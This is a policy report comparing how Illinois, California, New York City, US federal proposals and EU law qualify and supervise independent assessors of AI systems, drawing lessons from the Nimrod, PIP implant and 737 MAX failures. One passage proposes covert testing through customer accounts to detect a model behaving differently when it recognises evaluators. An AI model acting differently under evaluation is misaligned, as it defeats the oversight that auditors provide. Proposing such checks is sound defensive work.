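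The report must also disclose the limits of the audit, including any important evidence or access that the auditor lacked. The auditor must keep the documents supporting its results for at least 10 years. A supervisor could then inspect them, but an auditor working under Illinois-style limits on notes and copies could find it hard to comply.

### Changing jobs

Earlier drafts of AB 1405 were stricter about employment. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025) proposed amendments in April 2025 to limit auditors' moves to and from the companies they audit. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), by July the bill would have banned auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of completing its audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months.

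The final law replaced the wait after an audit with a ban on seeking, negotiating or accepting a job while taking part in the audit. It kept the 12-month wait before an audit, but only for people whose old job gave them material responsibility for, or a material part in, the subject of the audit.

| Case | July 2025 draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| An auditor discusses a future job with the developer during the audit | No ban on talks, but the auditor can't accept for 12 months | Not allowed |
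| An auditor gets a job offer the day after completing the audit | Must wait 12 months | May accept |
| Someone who ran the developer's model security six months ago wants to audit it | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Someone who worked in the developer's sales department six months ago wants to audit its model security | Not allowed | Allowed |

The narrower wait before an audit seems sensible, since a former salesperson is unlikely to be judging their own decisions and the field can't spare many people. Dropping the wait afterwards is riskier. An auditor who expects a job offer from the company the following month has a reason to be lenient, even if no job talks take place until the report is finished. The compromise suggested above, a wait for lead auditors only, would have addressed the most serious cases without discouraging junior staff from joining audit firms.

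### Accountants and enforcement

Licensed accountants and accounting firms must register, but they can follow their profession's standards instead of California's rules on reports, independence and team competence. Those standards include the professional code of the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, the California Board of Accountancy investigates.

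The exemption for accountants avoids duplicate rules for people who already have a licensing board. Their professional code also requires competence and independence. But an accounting board has no particular expertise in frontier AI and may struggle to tell whether a firm had the right specialists. The exemption would be safer if accountants also had to meet the law's rule on team competence directly.

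For other auditors, the agency may investigate after someone reports misconduct. It can remove the auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general, but it must first give the auditor a chance to contest a removal or correct the problem. Auditors may not punish employees who report violations. This protection matters because employees are likely to be the best source of information, since the agency has no duty to inspect finished audits and clients have little reason to report a lenient auditor.

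The agency estimated that running the register under the July 2025 version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). Registration fees may not exceed the reasonable costs of running the system. If fees had to cover $5 million and 50 auditors registered, each would pay $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but a small nonprofit might not be able to.

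### Independent verification organizations

SB 813, the California bill that stalled in 2025, also became law in September 2026, in a very different form. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes two proposals that legislators dropped. Under an early version, the attorney general would have approved private organizations to certify AI models. If a certified model later harmed someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. A later version would have created a state commission to write safety standards.

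Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency decides which auditors qualify as independent verification organizations (IVOs). It has until January 1, 2028 to develop and publish the criteria. The law requires it to consider at least whether an applicant:

- can assess the risks of an AI system and identify suitable measures and methods
- has staff or contractors with enough technical expertise
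- manages its conflicts of interest, and charges market rates that do not depend on the results
- is free from the assessed company's control and does not depend on it for operations or management

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's status for reasons such as false statements, conflicts of interest or weak cybersecurity. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and on relevant changes to its governance and funding.

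Before settling the criteria, the agency has to consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know a great deal about what a good assessment requires, but their employers may later hire the IVOs and would benefit from criteria that are easy to meet. Publishing each group's proposals, and who made them, would help outsiders notice if the companies' engineers had pushed for easier criteria.

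No company has to use an IVO. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, describes the framework as voluntary and flexible. Its main incentive is that if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system was audited under a standard identified through this process is relevant evidence, though not conclusive.

### What business groups objected to

The Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and EY, opposed both bills. In a letter on AB 1405, it argued that AI auditing was immature because it lacked comprehensive standards, sufficient resources and a robust framework for auditors' professional conduct (Business Software Alliance, 2025). On SB 813, it argued that California should decide where it needs independent verification before creating a system for the organizations that do it (Business Software Alliance, 2026).

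Each argument is reasonable, but together they could delay audits indefinitely. One opposes requiring audits because nobody oversees the auditors, and the other opposes overseeing auditors because the state doesn't require audits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that the lack of rules on who may audit was the main obstacle to requiring audits, which is a reason to write those rules first. TechEquity Action, which supported AB 1405, similarly told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that a new field needs structure and standards to grow.

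The Alliance makes a stronger case about competence, pointing out that SB 813 does not require an IVO to have a minimum level of experience, a record of comparable work, accreditation or independently validated methods. The agency could add such requirements, but it could also approve organizations of very different quality. Requiring a long record would exclude nearly everyone because the field is so new. Testing whether applicants can find flaws planted in models would be a fairer way to raise the standard.

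Another objection is that California's criteria could diverge from international standards, so that companies would need different audits in different places. The law requires the agency to align its criteria with existing standards "to the extent practicable". Few detailed standards exist for frontier models, so the danger seems small for now, but it will grow if other states write their own criteria.

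The Alliance also fears that companies will feel obliged to buy a "voluntary" audit in case someone sues them. It wanted the law to say that the absence of an audit cannot by itself establish negligence. The final text partly meets that request, since it creates no liability solely for failing to comply with a standard. Some pressure to buy audits will remain, which people who want more companies audited will see as an advantage.

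Business groups persuaded legislators to remove the seven-member commission in August 2026. The California Chamber of Commerce had objected that the commission could not know enough to set standards for medicine, finance and every other use of AI. Legislators did not adopt the Alliance's preferred alternative, impact assessments, in which companies examine the risks of their own systems. Such assessments are useful, but the employees who write them report to the same boss as the people who want to release the product.

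Not all AI companies share these objections. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois law, which requires audits, even though OpenAI belongs to the Alliance.

### Hiring tools in New York City

Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to have them independently audited for bias and to publish a summary of the results. The city's rules disqualify any auditor who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or who works for the employer or vendor, or has a financial interest in either, during the audit. The rules don't require auditors to have any particular qualification.

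For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers for these audits, and they found audits for only 18. The other 373 had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that play a large enough part in a hiring decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider can't easily tell an employer that has no such tool from one that is ignoring the law.

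Illinois leaves less room for this because its thresholds are amounts of computing power and revenue. A developer could dispute its figures, but less easily than an employer can dispute how much a recruiter relies on a score. Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state from January 2027, a year before the audits begin.

### The White House accord and the House draft

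The accord of September 29, 2026 has the fewest rules for assessors, and it does not define what makes an assessor good or independent. It does require an independent committee of each company's board to oversee the findings and the response to them, which could help a good assessor be heard. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Alongside the accord, President Trump plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

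The timetable makes this worse because the signatories will choose auditors before settling the standards for the controls those auditors are supposed to examine. According to Stan, the signatories (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) will hire their auditors by December 31 but have set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Desai recommends that assessors disclose commercial relationships before they start and submit to independent quality review. A signatory could write both requirements into its audit contract this month, along with California's conflict test, without waiting for any government.

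Licensing would be much stricter. Virginia has so far only studied it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, would introduce it nationally. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the draft would have CAISI license IVOs and set their qualifications, conflict-of-interest rules and standards of practice. Large frontier developers would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year and give it timely access to unredacted materials, personnel and records. The IVO would assess both whether the developer had complied with the law and whether its framework was adequate.

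CAISI would also review audit results, refer problems to the attorney general, and suspend or revoke the licenses of IVOs that broke the rules. Licensing would fill the largest gap in the Illinois law, because a public body would judge assessors before they started work. The system would depend on CAISI being willing to discipline the few organizations able to do the audits.

A federal law of this kind could also replace the Illinois audit. Illinois can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose audit and incident-reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to its own, and developers may then comply with the federal requirements instead. The White House accord probably would not qualify, because it is voluntary and the federal document must require audits.

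### The rules compared

The table leaves out who appoints the assessor, because under all six instruments the company does.

| Instrument | Competence | Independence | Supervision of assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | "Demonstrated competence", including experience engaging frontier safety experts | No financial interest in either direction; pay can't depend on results; report discloses team members' conflicts | No approval or inspection of auditors |
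| California AB 1405 (registration compulsory from 2029) | Team must collectively have the necessary skills; accountants may follow professional standards | Broad conflict test; no auditing of own work; no job talks during the audit; 12-month wait for some former employees; accountants may follow professional standards | Public register; investigations after complaints; possible removal |
| California SB 813 (criteria due by 2028) | Agency sets criteria after considering expertise and methods | Agency considers conflicts and control by the assessed company; pay can't depend on results | Voluntary status that the agency can suspend or end; annual reports |
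| New York City (since 2023) | No specific qualification | No role in the tool; no job with or financial interest in the employer or vendor during the audit | No approval or inspection of auditors |
| White House accord (2026, voluntary) | Undefined | Required but undefined | None specified |
| House discussion draft (2026, not law) | CAISI would set qualifications | CAISI would set conflict-of-interest rules | Licensing, review of audit results, and suspension or revocation |

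## What European law requires of AI assessors

Illinois and California let AI auditors start work without anyone checking their competence. The European Union, by contrast, requires a public authority to approve organizations before they can assess certain AI systems, such as facial recognition and medical software. It is more lenient with evaluators of the most capable general-purpose models and auditors of large online platforms, because it lets the company being assessed decide who is qualified and hire them.

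### Which systems need an outside assessor

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets its most detailed assessment rules for "high-risk" AI systems. The provider, usually the system's developer, must show that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. Some providers may assess their own systems, while others need a notified body to do it. The table combines the rules in the European Commission's *Article 43* with the changes and new dates in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

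| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric system that fully follows official EU standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | December 2, 2027 |
| Biometric system for which such standards are missing or only partly followed | A notified body | December 2, 2027 |
| System for another listed use, such as hiring, education or running a power grid | The provider | December 2, 2027 |
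| AI in a product with its own safety law, such as a medical device or a lift | Whoever that product's law requires, often a notified body | August 2, 2028 |

If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, a public supervisory authority takes the place of the notified body.

Self-assessment is therefore more common than people might expect from the label "high-risk". For example, a company that sells software for screening job applicants can assess the software itself. The Commission may later extend outside assessment to such uses, but it has to consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

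AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the product's own law requires a third party to assess it. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) point out that most custom-made medical devices need no third-party assessment, even in the higher risk classes, so the high-risk rules do not apply to AI inside them. One of their examples is custom software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, where a mistake could kill the patient. Jacobs and colleagues work for Germany's accreditation body, which would gain from more compulsory assessment, but the gap they describe is real and the 2026 amendment did not close it.

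### What a notified body examines

Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the AI system's technical documentation and the provider's quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, developing and testing AI. The body keeps checking the management system afterwards.

Jacobs and colleagues argue that assessors need to examine both the company's quality management system and the product's technical documentation. A one-time test can't show how a system that keeps learning will behave next year, so the assessor needs to know how the company deals with changes. But a company with excellent procedures may still have built a bad product. For products with their own safety laws, the original Act did not require assessors to examine the AI quality management system. The Commission's 2025 proposal would have added that examination but dropped the separate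 check of the technical documentation, whereas the final amendment requires both.

A provider that substantially modifies its system needs a new assessment. If the system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented beforehand do not count as substantial modifications. Reassessing a system after every update would be impractical, but this exception means the assessor has to judge changes before they happen.

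### Competence, independence and insurance

Article 31 of the EU AI Act sets the rules for notified bodies. A body must always have enough technical, scientific, legal and administrative staff who know the relevant types of AI, data and the Act's requirements. This is stricter than the Illinois rule, which a firm might satisfy through past hiring. A notified body may use subcontractors, but its own staff must be competent to judge their work.

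The independence rules are also broader than those in Illinois. A notified body must be independent of the provider, of anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and of the provider's competitors, so OpenAI and Anthropic could not assess each other. The body, its top managers and its assessors may not take part in designing, developing or marketing high-risk AI systems. They may not do anything that might conflict with their independence of judgment, and Article 31 specifically mentions consulting.

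Article 31 lacks some familiar safeguards. It does not limit the share of its income that a body may get from one client, or make staff wait before taking a job with a company they have assessed. It also does not expressly forbid fees that depend on the result, although the general duty to safeguard impartiality probably rules them out.

Staff must keep what they learn secret, except from the national authorities that supervise them. This exception lets those authorities examine the evidence behind a careless approval, whereas Illinois officials have no clear right to an unredacted audit report.

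A notified body also needs "appropriate" liability insurance, unless the state accepts liability or does the assessment itself. Insurance makes it more likely that someone can pay for the harm a negligent assessment causes, and an insurer has reason to charge careless bodies more. But Article 31 sets no minimum amount. If a faulty diagnostic system harmed 10,000 patients, for example, a €5 million policy would cover only €500 each.

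### Matching the assessor to the technology

A body's approval covers only certain systems. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council added a list of codes that a body has to use when it applies for approval. Some codes refer to a system's use, such as emotion recognition, or to the law that covers a product. Others refer to the technology, with separate codes for systems that process images, systems that process text, and generative AI. A body that wants to assess an emotion recognition system built on a large language model would need the codes for both emotion recognition and generative AI.

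The weakest part of the list is a single code for all emerging technologies that no other code covers, explicitly including AI agents. A body could qualify by showing that it understands one of these technologies and then assess a quite different one. The codes describe what a body may assess, but the authorities still have to check whether it can do so competently.

Accreditation is the preferred way for a body to prove its competence. According to Jacobs and colleagues, European accreditation bodies recommend ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, for assessments under Annex VII because those assessments involve more than auditing a management system. The recommendation is not binding. Jacobs and colleagues consider the requirements for assessors well suited to the Act and direct most of their criticism at the choice of systems and procedures. None of these requirements calls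 for assessors to be tested with planted flaws.

### How many bodies exist

Probably no notified bodies have been designated under the AI Act yet. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, says designation can begin only after the EU and its member states have adopted further rules, perhaps in early 2027. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, only 9 of the 27 member states had full clarity in June 2026 about which national authorities would be responsible for the Act.

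Existing notified bodies for products may assess AI in those products if an authority has already checked their independence and competence against four paragraphs of Article 31. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028. The amendment's preamble describes this interim power as lasting 18 months from July 27, 2026. On that reading, it would expire about six months before the rules for products begin to apply. The binding text sets a deadline only for applying, so a body whose application is pending may be able to continue.

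Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, had already reported Team-NB's warning that too few organizations could review AI devices. The association now expects bottlenecks even with the extra year, because authorities must designate the bodies before they can assess a large number of devices. Its members would do the assessments and know their own capacity, but they also benefit from easier designation. The delay shows a drawback of requiring assessors to be approved in advance, which Illinois does not do.

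### When the Commission chooses the assessor

A provider that needs a notified body for a biometric system can normally choose any of these bodies, so it can look for a lenient one. The 2026 amendment made an exception for some systems under the direct supervision of the AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for general-purpose AI. These include systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems inside very large online platforms.

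If such a system needs a third-party assessment, the provider applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body. The provider pays the body, but the body acts on the Commission's behalf, and the Commission can withdraw the task immediately if the body does it badly. This resembles the assignment of auditors in Gujarat, but without the common fund or the repeat measurements used there. Few systems will be assessed this way, because most high-risk uses don't need a notified body and most AI in regulated products stays under national supervision.

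### Outside evaluators for frontier models

Notified bodies assess AI systems for particular uses and do not decide whether a frontier model is safe to release. The AI Act has separate obligations for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The developer must evaluate the model and reduce the risks, but the Act does not itself require an outside evaluator.

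The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, goes further. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused in 2025. According to the European Parliament and Council, following such a code does not create a legal presumption that a developer complies with the Act, but developers may rely on a code the Commission has found adequate.

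Signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. An evaluator is "adequately qualified" if it meets three conditions:

- It has significant expertise in the risk in question, and skill and experience in evaluating models.
- It has appropriate information security.
- It has agreed to protect any commercial secrets it needs to see.

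The first condition sensibly combines knowledge of the risk with knowledge of testing. The Code also gives examples of suitable backgrounds for evaluation teams in general, including a PhD, three years of relevant work, or having developed a widely used evaluation for that risk. Having developed such an evaluation is the closest of these to evidence of skill. The conditions for being qualified have no detailed rules on owning shares, consulting or future jobs.

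A developer may go without an outside evaluator in two situations. One is when the new model is at least as safe as a suitable earlier model with regard to the risk in question. This avoids wasting scarce evaluators' time on minor updates, but the developer makes the comparison itself, without an evaluator who might have shown that the new model was more dangerous than it looked.

The other exception applies when the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. The Code's example of a sufficient search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is hard to avoid while there are so few evaluators, but a developer could also use low pay or strict secrecy terms to discourage applicants and so qualify for it. It would be safer if a developer that used the exception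 had to publish the terms it offered and its reasons for rejecting each applicant.

The developer must explain in a report to the AI Office why it chose its evaluators, or why it used none. The Office can therefore object to a weak choice, though usually only after the developer has made it. The Code also bars signatories from retaliating against evaluators for publishing findings about released models, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules. These include not deliberately disrupting the service and giving the developer time to respond.

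### The Commission's own experts

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, rather than rely on evaluators the developer chose. It can use this power when the developer's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The experts must have relevant scientific or technical expertise and be independent of every AI provider, not only the one under investigation. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code.

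Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine developers that refuse access. This makes Article 92 the strongest European safeguard against evaluators losing access because they published an unwelcome result. Experts are hard to find, however, because a ban on ties to any AI provider excludes even more people than a cooling-off period would.

The 2026 amendment similarly lets the AI Office appoint outside experts and auditors for the AI systems it supervises. The Office may also borrow staff from national authorities if the authorities agree.

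### Yearly audits of online platforms

Europe already has some experience of auditing how technology companies manage risk. The Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the risks their services create, such as harm to children or to elections, and take measures to reduce them. Article 37 also requires them to pay for an independent audit of their compliance at least once a year.

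An audit firm must meet these conditions:

- It has not sold the company non-audit services related to the matters under audit in the previous 12 months, and promises not to do so for 12 months afterwards.
- It has not audited the company under Article 37 for more than ten consecutive years.
- Its fee does not depend on the result.
- It has proven expertise in risk management, and technical competence and capabilities.
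- It has proven objectivity and professional ethics, based particularly on codes of practice or other suitable standards.

The consulting ban is clearer than anything in the Illinois law because it specifies dates and applies both before and after the audit. But it covers only work related to the audit, so a firm could, for example, earn €2 million from the audit and €20 million from giving the same company tax advice. Ten years is also a long time for one firm to audit the same company.

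Several firms can combine their expertise, as long as each is independent. Nobody has to approve an auditor beforehand, so the platform decides whether the firm's expertise is "proven". Before the DSA became law, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned in *Taming the Few* (2021) that platforms might capture the auditors they choose and pay.

The DSA's rules on access are stronger. Platforms must give auditors all relevant data, let them enter premises, answer their questions and not try to influence them. Under the amendment to the AI Act, if an AI system is part of a very large platform, regulators look first at the platform's DSA risk assessment, countermeasures and audit.

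### What the first platform audits produced

The first platforms published their audit reports in late 2024. Most of the work went to large accounting and consulting firms. EY audited Google and Meta, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. Holistic AI, which specializes in assessing AI, audited Wikipedia. So a smaller technical firm could win such work, but the biggest companies preferred firms with long experience of corporate audits.

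Auditors give each obligation a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Under the Commission's rules for these audits, one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion on the company's legal obligations negative. Negative opinions were common in the first round, even for companies that had passed most of the individual checks, because passing every check is much harder than passing most of them. For example, a company with a 98% chance of passing each of 50 separate checks has only a 36% chance of passing them all (0.98^50). The overall opinion is therefore not very informative, and readers need the conclusions on each obligation.

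These results are some evidence that paid auditors would not approve everything. But it is easier to report a missing form or a late notice than to tell a client that its main product endangers children. The DSA requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks without defining how effective they must be. With no agreed benchmarks, auditors relied partly on definitions and criteria that the companies supplied, which gives a company a better chance of passing even if its auditor is honest.

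Some auditors also gave no conclusion on obligations that the Commission was already investigating. An audit firm may understandably not want to contradict a regulator, but this left readers without an independent opinion where they most wanted one.

A company that receives anything other than a positive opinion must adopt a report within one month explaining how it will follow the auditor's recommendations. It may reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes what it will do instead.

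The Commission has continued to investigate platforms itself. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million over misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' data access. Auditors of frontier AI also lack agreed criteria. The platform audits suggest that independent experts should write these criteria before the first audit, because otherwise the company being audited is likely to write them.

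## Accidents and frauds that assessors failed to stop

Europe's platform audits are too recent to show what happens when an assessor misses something serious. The evidence from older industries is clearer because investigators and courts have examined what assessors knew and did before several disasters. In three of the four cases below, the assessor worked for a separate organization.

### The Nimrod: an adviser who signed without reading

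On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed during the refueling and touched a very hot pipe. Design changes in about 1969, 1979 and 1989 had created the danger.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the safety case for the Ministry of Defence, and the ministry's Nimrod team finished it. QinetiQ, a defense technology company, was the independent adviser.

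QinetiQ's customer was the ministry, so it had no obvious reason to protect BAE. But QinetiQ had once been part of the ministry, as The Independent reported. At first, about 80% of its revenue came from ministry contracts, according to evidence in the *Select Committee on Public Accounts Minutes of Evidence*. Other professions set far lower limits on an auditor's revenue from one client.

QinetiQ could have found that BAE's work was unfinished by reading BAE's reports. BAE had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and the fire hazard was among them. At the handover meetings, BAE deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards it had left this way. QinetiQ sent someone poorly briefed to the critical meeting, asked no intelligent questions, and later signed off the work without reading any of the reports, according to the inquiry's summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon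 Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The ministry's own team also failed to read the reports carefully, then rated the fire risk "tolerable".

In the arithmetic from the start of this report, QinetiQ's chance of seeing the evidence was close to zero, although nobody had refused it access. Better engineers would not have helped unless they opened the file. Haddon-Cave called QinetiQ's approach "fundamentally lax and compliant", which fits a careless adviser as well as it fits one that doesn't want to disappoint its main customer.

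QinetiQ also never clarified its role, and the ministry's team never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case. Almost everyone assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, the task was to gather documents showing that the aircraft was safe, not to look for gaps. An AI auditor could make the same mistake by collecting a developer's test results without asking which dangers nobody had tested for.

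One inexpensive safeguard is to require assessors to state what they examined, as Illinois will require of AI auditors. Such a rule would have forced QinetiQ either to disclose that it had read nothing or to lie.

### What the Nimrod inquiry changed

The government accepted almost all of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations. In April 2010 it created the Military Aviation Authority, which writes safety rules for military aircraft and audits the units that fly and maintain them. Engineers in the more senior airworthiness posts now must be Chartered Engineers. The ministry also took ownership of safety cases for aircraft in service, though it still relies on manufacturers for the initial design case.

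*MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, a 2012 report by the MAA External Audit Panel, reviewed these reforms. The panel found that people responsible for air safety recognized the new regulator's independence and that the regulator's audits were improving, but that it had never been fully staffed. The panel did not establish whether the ministry's purchasing staff could now question manufacturers effectively. Their failure to do so had been one of the main weaknesses in the Nimrod case.

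The ministry rejected Haddon-Cave's proposal for a single professional body to set standards for safety experts and accredit them, preferring to work with existing engineering institutions. The new regulator reports to the ministry's most senior civil servant, so it is independent of the people who operate the aircraft but not of the ministry as a whole.

This is good evidence that the ministry carried out the reforms, but only weak evidence that they prevented accidents. The Nimrod's safety record can't show whether they did, because the RAF retired that version of the aircraft the day before the regulator opened.

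Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, later warned against "paper safety" and against customers who outsource their thinking along with the work. The second warning also applies to any AI company or government that hires an evaluator but has no staff who can judge the quality of the evaluation.

### PIP: a certificate for the wrong silicone

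Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled most of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. The fraud came to light in 2010, after an estimated 300,000 or more women had received the implants. PIP could sell them throughout Europe because TÜV Rheinland, acting as a notified body, had certified the company's quality system.

PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland. The firm's task was to audit PIP's quality system, according to Bristows' *Case analysis Elisabeth Schmitt v TUV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*. Its inspectors announced their visits in advance, which gave PIP's staff time to hide the industrial silicone. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted to police that he had told employees to deceive the inspectors, and a French court convicted him of fraud in 2013.

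TÜV Rheinland has always maintained that PIP deceived it, but there had been warning signs. In 2000 the US Food and Drug Administration inspected PIP's manufacturing and published a letter listing serious faults. The letter concerned implants filled with salt water, so it didn't reveal the silicone fraud, but it was a reason to watch the company more closely.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that surprise visits, product tests and a proper review of PIP's business records could have exposed the fraud. The records alone might well have been enough. As a hypothetical example, a company that sells 100,000 implants a year, each containing 300 grams of gel, needs 30 tonnes of gel. If its invoices cover only 10 tonnes of the approved kind, most of the implants must contain something else.

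German judges asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether TÜV Rheinland had been obliged to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records. The court answered in its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). It explained in a press release that notified bodies such as TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to do these things, but had to act if they had evidence that a device might not comply. This rule is weak against fraud because, if a company hides the evidence, the assessor has no duty to look for it.

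The main failures were therefore the assessment's limited scope and the assessor's limited access. TÜV Rheinland had plenty of technical expertise, which its staff could have used in product tests. PIP's right to choose its assessor may have contributed, but there is no good evidence that PIP picked TÜV Rheinland for being lenient.

Courts took years to decide who should pay. Notified bodies exist to protect patients, but national law determines whether patients can claim damages from them, as Brick Court Chambers noted. A court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, regardless of whether PIP had deceived it, while German courts rejected patients' claims, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. Higher French courts then reversed one another, and in 2021 a Paris appeal court again found TÜV Rheinland negligent. An assessor that has to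 pay damages only in some countries, and more than ten years later, has less reason to be careful than one that expects to pay promptly everywhere.

AI evaluators can carry out an inexpensive equivalent of a surprise visit by testing a model through an ordinary customer account, at a time the developer doesn't know, and comparing the results with those from the official test. A large difference could mean that the developer supplied a different model or different safeguards for the official test, or that the model behaved differently because it recognized the evaluators.

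### Stricter rules, then too few assessors

In 2013 the European Commission tightened the supervision of notified bodies for medical devices. Experts from the Commission and other countries began to join national authorities in assessing these bodies, which made it harder for one lenient authority to approve a weak one. The Commission also recommended surprise visits to manufacturers, with product tests, at least once every three years.

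A new EU law on medical devices followed in 2017. It required every notified body to apply for designation again, under stricter rules on staff expertise and impartiality. It also made surprise visits compulsory, but only once every five years. If visits come exactly five years apart and a company starts a fraud at a random time, the fraud lasts two and a half years on average before the next visit, and longer if the inspectors miss it.

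The number of notified bodies had already fallen from about 80 in 2012 to fewer than 60 by 2018. Only about 20 had qualified under the new law when it began to apply in May 2021. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted about 8,000 applications for new certificates and received about 2,000. More than 17,000 old certificates were due to expire in the first five months of 2024.

Manufacturers and doctors warned that hospitals would lose safe and useful devices. In March 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for most others. Certificates issued under the old, weaker rules therefore stayed valid for longer than legislators had planned.

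The new rules raised the standard that a notified body has to meet, but it is much less clear whether they made patients safer. Some bodies that left the market may have been careless, and others may have decided that the paperwork wasn't worth it. A smaller market doesn't show that the worst assessors left, which was also true when small American auditors left after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Surprise visits are also hard to evaluate from the outside, because companies that behave better for fear of a visit don't appear in any count of detected frauds.

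The EU would have had fewer problems if it had qualified enough assessors before setting a deadline for manufacturers. Governments that want to license AI assessors can still qualify them first. If they fixed audit dates without checking that there were enough assessors, they would face the same choice the EU did in 2023, between withdrawing products and extending certificates it no longer considered good enough.

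### The 737 MAX: Boeing employees acting for the regulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused new flight control software, called MCAS, to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and Boeing had not described the software in the pilots' manuals.

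The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the MAX in March 2017, but Boeing's own engineers did much of the work. American law lets the FAA delegate approvals to a manufacturer's employees, called authorized representatives. Boeing selected and paid its representatives, who were supposed to act on the FAA's behalf. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 plans for certifying the MAX. About 45 FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 people in Boeing's program.

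The FAA had sound reasons to delegate assessment to Boeing's engineers. They knew the aircraft far better than outsiders did and had the kind of access that AI evaluators usually have to negotiate for. The FAA also could not have hired enough specialists to do the work itself.

One authorized representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them to the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design adequately, according to Business Jet Traveler. Boeing also knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator, and that the pilot considered the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing did not share the simulator result with the FAA and had no legal duty to do so.

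The assessors therefore failed mostly because they lacked independence. An engineer who reported a problem to the FAA could delay a product that their own managers depended on. In a 2016 survey of Boeing's authorized representatives, 39% of respondents said they perceived undue pressure.

The FAA's own technical experts were further from Boeing, but FAA managers sometimes overruled them "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). A rule that protects assessors from the developer's managers is incomplete if the assessors' own managers can overrule them without publicly explaining why.

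Competence and scope mattered too. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and key FAA staff did not learn of the change in time to reconsider the risk. Different FAA offices saw different parts of the system, like the biologist and the security tester in the earlier example.

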